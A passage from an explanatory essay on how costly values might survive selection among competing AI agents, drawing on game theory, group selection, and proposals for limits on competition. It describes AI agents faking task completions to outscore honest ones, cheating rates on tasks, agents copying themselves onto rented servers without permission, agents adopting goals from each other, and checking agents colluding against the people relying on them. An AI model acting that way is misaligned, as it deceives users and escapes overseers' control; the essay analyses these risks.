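A company can therefore suffer a serious penalty after insisting on such limits and still attract enormous investment. But its success doesn't show what the limits cost it, since investors may have bought the shares because of them, despite them or without thinking about them. A company whose product is in high demand can also afford to lose a large buyer, just as a bank with little competition could afford its owner's prejudice. A better test would compare a developer that insisted on limits with one that didn't but had an equally good model.

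Anthropic may also have thought that its limits would reassure other customers or its staff, in which case the limits were partly instrumental. Even so, the dispute shows that governments don't always protect costly values, since here the government penalized the company that kept its limits.

### Honest and dishonest models on the same market

The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) gave these rates in December across 25 scenarios:

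| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Despite competition, these models differ in how honest they are. Two of them come from the same developer, so companies' attitudes to cheating don't fully explain the differences.

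But selection requires more than variation. The rates don't show whether honest models gain customers, or whether their successors will also be honest. They also don't show whether a model cares about honesty or has merely learned not to cheat on tests.

Whether honesty puts a model at a disadvantage depends on how carefully buyers check its work. Suppose two agents can each complete 80 of 100 tasks. The honest one admits to 20 failures, while the other fakes 15 of the tasks it couldn't do and admits to 5. A buyer who counts only reported successes will choose the dishonest agent, because it reports 95 and the honest one reports 80. A buyer who checks ten of the 100 tasks at random has about an 82 percent chance of catching at least one fake. Researchers would need to track sales and cheating rates over several generations of models to find out which kind of buyer is more common.

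### When agents influence each other

Owners may lose some control over selection when agents influence each other directly. In a 2026 incident, agents seem to have adopted goals from one another through a shared message board. Chassang compares this to the spread of ideas rather than the copying of whole agents.

Rana and Singh propose a way to tell when a group of agents has begun to form an evolving population. They would check five things:

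- whether the agents can start new copies without permission
- whether prompts, memories or tools pass to later versions
- whether something changes them along the way
- whether rewards, sales or survival favour some versions over others
- whether the agents can reach outside systems, such as websites and cloud servers

The composing trader might meet the middle three conditions while its owner still controlled every copy. If it could also rent a server and copy itself there, its owner's love of music would no longer protect it.

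Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to record how prompts, memories and tools descend from earlier versions. Such records could help researchers trace what happened to a costly value. If composing traders disappeared, researchers might be able to tell whether owners had deleted the instruction to compose, the agents had rewritten it, or the composers had left fewer copies.

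## Which of these mechanisms could work among AI agents

AI agents are easier to copy and edit than people and, in principle, easier to read. These differences strengthen some of the mechanisms that can preserve costly values and weaken others.

| Mechanism | What it needs | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Costly signals | A quality that partners can't check more cheaply | Any act that reveals the quality |
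| Observable commitment | Partners who can see a value and offer its holder better terms | Values that change how an agent treats its partners |
| Norm enforcement | Agents that need each other and can detect offenders | Whatever conduct the norm requires |
| Group selection | Distinct groups that stay separate and replace each other | Norms that help their group |
| By-products | A useful trait that is hard to separate from the costly one | The costly trait, until someone separates them |
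| Weak selection | Small costs, few competitors or little time | Any cheap value, with luck |
| Owners' preferences | Owners who control copying and can afford the cost | Whatever owners notice and like |
| Deliberate rule | An authority that binds every serious rival | Whatever the rule specifies |

### Readable code

A costly signal is useful when partners can't see what an agent is like. If agents could read each other's code, the composer's music would be weak evidence of good character, but the composer's commitments would be useful because it could prove that it would keep them.

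Game theorists study such proofs using programs that read one another's code. In the earlier example game, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Two copies earn 3 each, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) calls this a program equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing its code.

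Such a program could protect the composer's music even though the music lowers the payoff by 0.5 per game, much as players who punished newcomers could go on burning wealth. A player who deletes the line about music gets at most 1 instead of 2.5, because the other program no longer recognises it as a copy and defects. But the program would also defect against a copy with one extra space. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate whenever they can prove that the other side will cooperate too. These tolerate differences in wording, but they protect only the cooperation and not the music, since a player who drops the music and still provably cooperates gets 3 instead of 2.5.

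Real agents usually have only partial information about each other. They may be able to question a partner or know which company trained it. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with programs that had partial information about each other. The more information the programs had, the more cooperation they could sustain, and the more cooperation spread under simulated selection. The researchers warn that this could also let agents assigned to check each other's work collude against the people relying on them.

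*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used strategies written in plain English instead of programs. One player has 60 units and decides, after reading the other's strategy, whether to keep everything or share it equally. A language model works out what that player's strategy implies. In a tournament of nine strategies, the seven that shared conditionally took the top seven places. The one that always shared came eighth, and the one that never shared came last because only the unconditional sharer gave it anything.

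Unconditional sharing is the closest thing to a costly value in this tournament, and how well it does depends on which norm the other players enforce. One strategy punishes unconditional sharers because they support selfish players. Another protects them by refusing to share with anyone who would exploit them. Under Glass's assumptions, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, so exploiting unconditional sharers pays off only if they outnumber their protectors by more than five to one. This protection would help the composer less, because the composer's problem is the expense of music, not exploitation.

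The players also couldn't lie, because the language model carried out each strategy as written. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi (2023) doubts that advanced AI systems will be so easy to read. If they resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more from each other's code than we can learn from each other's brains. Even ordinary code can mislead experts. In a 2015 contest, programmers wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked legitimate but secretly let one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

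Reading another agent's code may also be useless or harmful. Glass describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three ignored it and played at random. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work showing that agents able to simulate each other can make new kinds of threats, which may leave them worse off. Where code stays hard to read, commitments are somewhat less useful, and agents have more reason to rely on costly signals again.

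### Agents that need one another

Norm enforcement could preserve the composer's music even if nobody had any use for it. Millidge lists conditions under which cooperation, and the values that support it, tend to evolve. Agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from each other, ways to communicate, a memory of past behaviour, and limits on how much they can calculate. They must also face some risk of cheating, or they would not need values that guard against it.

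AI agents may communicate and remember better than people do, because they could exchange internal states directly and keep complete records. They could also expect to deal with each other for a very long time. They are less certain to have equal power. Millidge points out that an agent can be more powerful than any other agent but still weaker than all the others combined, so the others could unite against it. But one commenter on his talk noted that an AI that gets more chips can use them to run more copies of itself. If those copies could do everything its trading partners did, a boycott would hardly hurt it.

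The limit on calculation matters because Millidge thinks of many values as shortcuts. Suppose that keeping a promise brings 10, breaking it unnoticed brings 15, and getting caught costs 100. In half of all deals the chance of getting caught is 1 percent, and in the other half it is 20 percent. An agent that can't tell these deals apart averages about 3 if it always cheats and 10 if it is always honest. An agent that can tell them apart will cheat only in the safer half and average nearly 12. More computing power could therefore remove honesty, unless partners could read an agent's intentions and refuse to deal with one that calculates like this.

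Millidge also expects many human values to fade if monitoring becomes good enough to make cheating impossible. Such monitoring would make a norm of composing music easier to enforce, because others would notice at once if an agent stopped. But enforcement would preserve only the composing, not the love of music.

### Copies, groups and mergers

Exact copying helps group selection. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 members of one group carried a costly norm, compared with 20 of the 100 in the other. Differences between the groups accounted for 36 percent of the total variation. If one group consisted entirely of copies of a carrier and the other of copies of a non-carrier, that share would be 100 percent, and non-carriers could not outcompete carriers within either group.

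That advantage lasts only while the copies stay identical. Editing one prompt can create free-riders, and Millidge compares them to cancer cells, which multiply at the expense of the body. Bostrom suggests that an agent about to change itself could give a trusted copy the power to reverse the change. This would protect the agent's values from accidents, but not from rivals that never held them.

Groups of AI agents may also be hard to keep apart. Millidge imagines agents merging their weights or their aims instead of trading. If the two groups in the example mixed their members at random, almost all the variation between them would disappear. He also expects groups to grow, because an AI could send a copy of itself to conquer a province, while a pharaoh had to send a general who might rebel. If such groups grew until only one remained, selection between groups would end.

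A norm that helps a group in one environment may not help it in another. In a simulation with 100 runs per condition, *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) found that groups of altruists did best in a harsh environment, while groups that mixed altruists with selfish agents did best in a rich one.

In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) modelled how strong group boundaries might protect variety in human creative work. Some people in the model use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions, while others use it as a substitute that produces most of the work. Everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person they can find, but most end up less skilled than that person. Those who use AI as a substitute fall short by less, but their results also vary less, so few of them do much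 better than the person they learned from.

In one of the paper's settings, using AI as a substitute halves both the typical shortfall and the spread of results. Using it as a complement cuts the shortfall by a fifth and the spread by a twentieth. Suppose the typical shortfall without AI is 4 points and the spread is 1. By the model's formula, 1,000 learners would then do as follows:

| Use of AI | Average learner, compared with teacher | Best of 1,000 learners, compared with teacher |
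|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 1.7 points below | 1.7 points above |
| Complement | 2.7 points below | 3.9 points above |

The best learner becomes the next generation's teacher, so groups of complement users improve faster in the long run. But individuals copy whoever is more skilled now. When everyone could learn from everyone else, substitute users took over the population. Complement users could win when people belonged to groups and learned mostly within them. In the researchers' wider tests, more than about 90 percent of encounters had to be within the group for this to happen.

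The model is about people who use AI, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that little data supports it so far. Such strict boundaries would probably be hard to maintain among AI agents, since a developer can copy a successful prompt from a rival on another continent. In the model, variety also eventually benefits the whole group by making it more skilled. A group of composers would get no such benefit if its music improved nothing else.

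### Selection and drift among digital minds

The economist Robin Hanson thinks human cultures already face too little selection. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that individuals can't easily change norms and status markers alone, so these improve mainly through selection among whole cultures. He says that, compared with a few centuries ago, cultures vary less, selection between them is weaker, and their norms drift faster. He suspects this drift has caused birth rates to fall.

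Hanson expects much stronger selection among digital minds. Unless regulation prevented it, copying would push their wages down to subsistence, and badly adapted cultures could again succumb to poverty or war. He is less sure how varied cultures would be, because easy communication favours a single world culture but groups might respond differently to the arrival of digital minds. If digital minds inherit our attitudes to change, he sees no reason for them to drift at a very different rate than we do.

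A costly value may depend for its survival on the cultural drift that worries Hanson, because weak selection between cultures allows useless rituals to continue as well as low birth rates. He also thinks human control over digital minds is a neglected downside of AI safety, because it might stop them from forming their own cultures. But the same control would protect an AI agent's composing if its owner liked music.

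Without protection, even a tiny disadvantage matters when generations are short. At a disadvantage of 0.1 percent per generation, composers would fall from half of the population to 1 percent in about 4,600 generations, which is about six months if each generation lasts an hour. If a few models supply the whole market, luck may outweigh the disadvantage, but it could just as easily eliminate the composers.

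A love of music might also survive as a by-product of something useful. A taste learned from human writing might be hard to separate from a model's other abilities, just as accuracy was hard to separate from long answers in the market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated. But an owner who only wanted to save money could tell the model in its prompt not to compose music, which would end the expense even if the taste remained.

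### Limits on competition

An owner who enjoys music can protect her AI composer from rival agents, but she still competes with owners who spend nothing on music. If her country subsidises her, it competes with countries that offer no such subsidy. Bostrom argues that selection will keep recurring at higher levels until there is a power without rivals, which he calls a singleton.

Bostrom would rather not ban agents without worthwhile lives of their own, because they may still do useful work. He prefers to tax them and subsidise agents whose lives are worthwhile. Suppose composers hold a tenth of a country's capital and other traders hold the rest. The composers' capital grows by 9 percent a year, and the other traders' capital grows by 10 percent. If the country took 1 percent of the other traders' earnings and gave it to the composers to reinvest, both groups' capital would grow by 9.9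 percent a year. But a neighbouring country that started out equally rich, with neither composers nor the tax, would be about two and a half times as rich after a thousand years. Only a singleton could keep up the subsidy without eventually falling behind someone else.

Bostrom's examples of singletons that aren't dictatorships include a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a widely shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. A singleton could leave most of life alone and allow experiments, intervening only when an experiment threatened the basic arrangement. He acknowledges that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

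Carlsmith questions whether anyone could limit competition well. The authority would have to foresee new threats, manage its own internal conflicts, and control selection at many levels without stopping growth and learning. People who campaign for an ideal form of central control may also get a worse one, such as a monopoly that keeps out newcomers or a state in which nothing improves.

It is also uncertain what such control would save. Carlsmith points out that locusts would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and that consciousness might come with such intelligence. He still wouldn't risk unlimited competition, because he thinks it could plausibly turn out very badly. When a questioner suggested forbidding only locust-like values, Carlsmith replied that this would help if few other values were dangerous, but that someone would have to check the others too.

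Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers usually won when the two fought over territory.

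The case for world government is that it could forbid practices that would otherwise spread because they help one side win. Assadi's main reservation is the risk of tyranny. The lack of rivals would protect a tyrant as well as the composer. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who pointed out that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

Independent powers can coordinate without putting one authority in charge. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and drew lots for fishing spots. Each boat then moved along one spot a day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. AI could help larger powers make similar agreements, perhaps by building "treaty bots" that enforce the terms. But each side would have to trust that the other hadn't hidden a flaw in the machine, as the programmers did in the warhead contest.

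If defenders had a strong advantage, agreement would be unnecessary, because a community could ignore its competitors without being conquered. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean kept hunting and gathering for thousands of years because farmers couldn't reach them. Their protection weakened when ships improved, and nobody knows whether future technology will favour attack or defence.

Assadi uses these three conditions to estimate the minimum risk of an evolutionary future. For example, someone might put the chance of no world government at 70 percent, the chance that coordination then also fails at 60 percent, and the chance that defenders then lack a strong advantage at 50 percent. Multiplying these gives at least a 21 percent chance of an evolutionary future, assuming that humanity doesn't die out or lose control to AI first. Assadi adds that people who think competition drives history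 should be sceptical of their own ability to stop it.

Limits adopted early could last a long time. MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Beyond existential risk* (2026) that people can substantially influence the long-term future through the values, institutions and distributions of power that become locked in. A poorly worded limit might then be as hard to remove as a good one.

### Where the composer could keep composing

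If clients value the composer's music only as a sign of reliability, the composer will lose their support once they accept an audit instead. If it deals only with exact copies of itself, the group can survive a few newcomers. But a rival group of plain traders could also cooperate only with its own copies. In the example game, if traders meet at random and composers spend 0.5 on music at every meeting, the plain traders do better once they make up more than 37.5 percent of the market. The composers would therefore be safe from a small start-up but not from a large company that switched all its agents to plain trading at once.

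An owner who loves music can keep the composer running for as long as she can afford it, but her heirs may not share her taste. A law requiring every trader to spend a tenth of its earnings on music would last longer if no rival could escape it. But traders that don't care about music could comply by buying the cheapest songs. If a government subsidised composers instead, those traders would have a reason to pose as composers. Either policy could support a lot of music even if the agents that care about it disappeared.

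A secure defence would let the composer continue without clients, allies or a subsidy, as long as its owner left it alone and it could keep earning its 10 percent. Its share of the world's capital would still shrink, but it would write more music every year.
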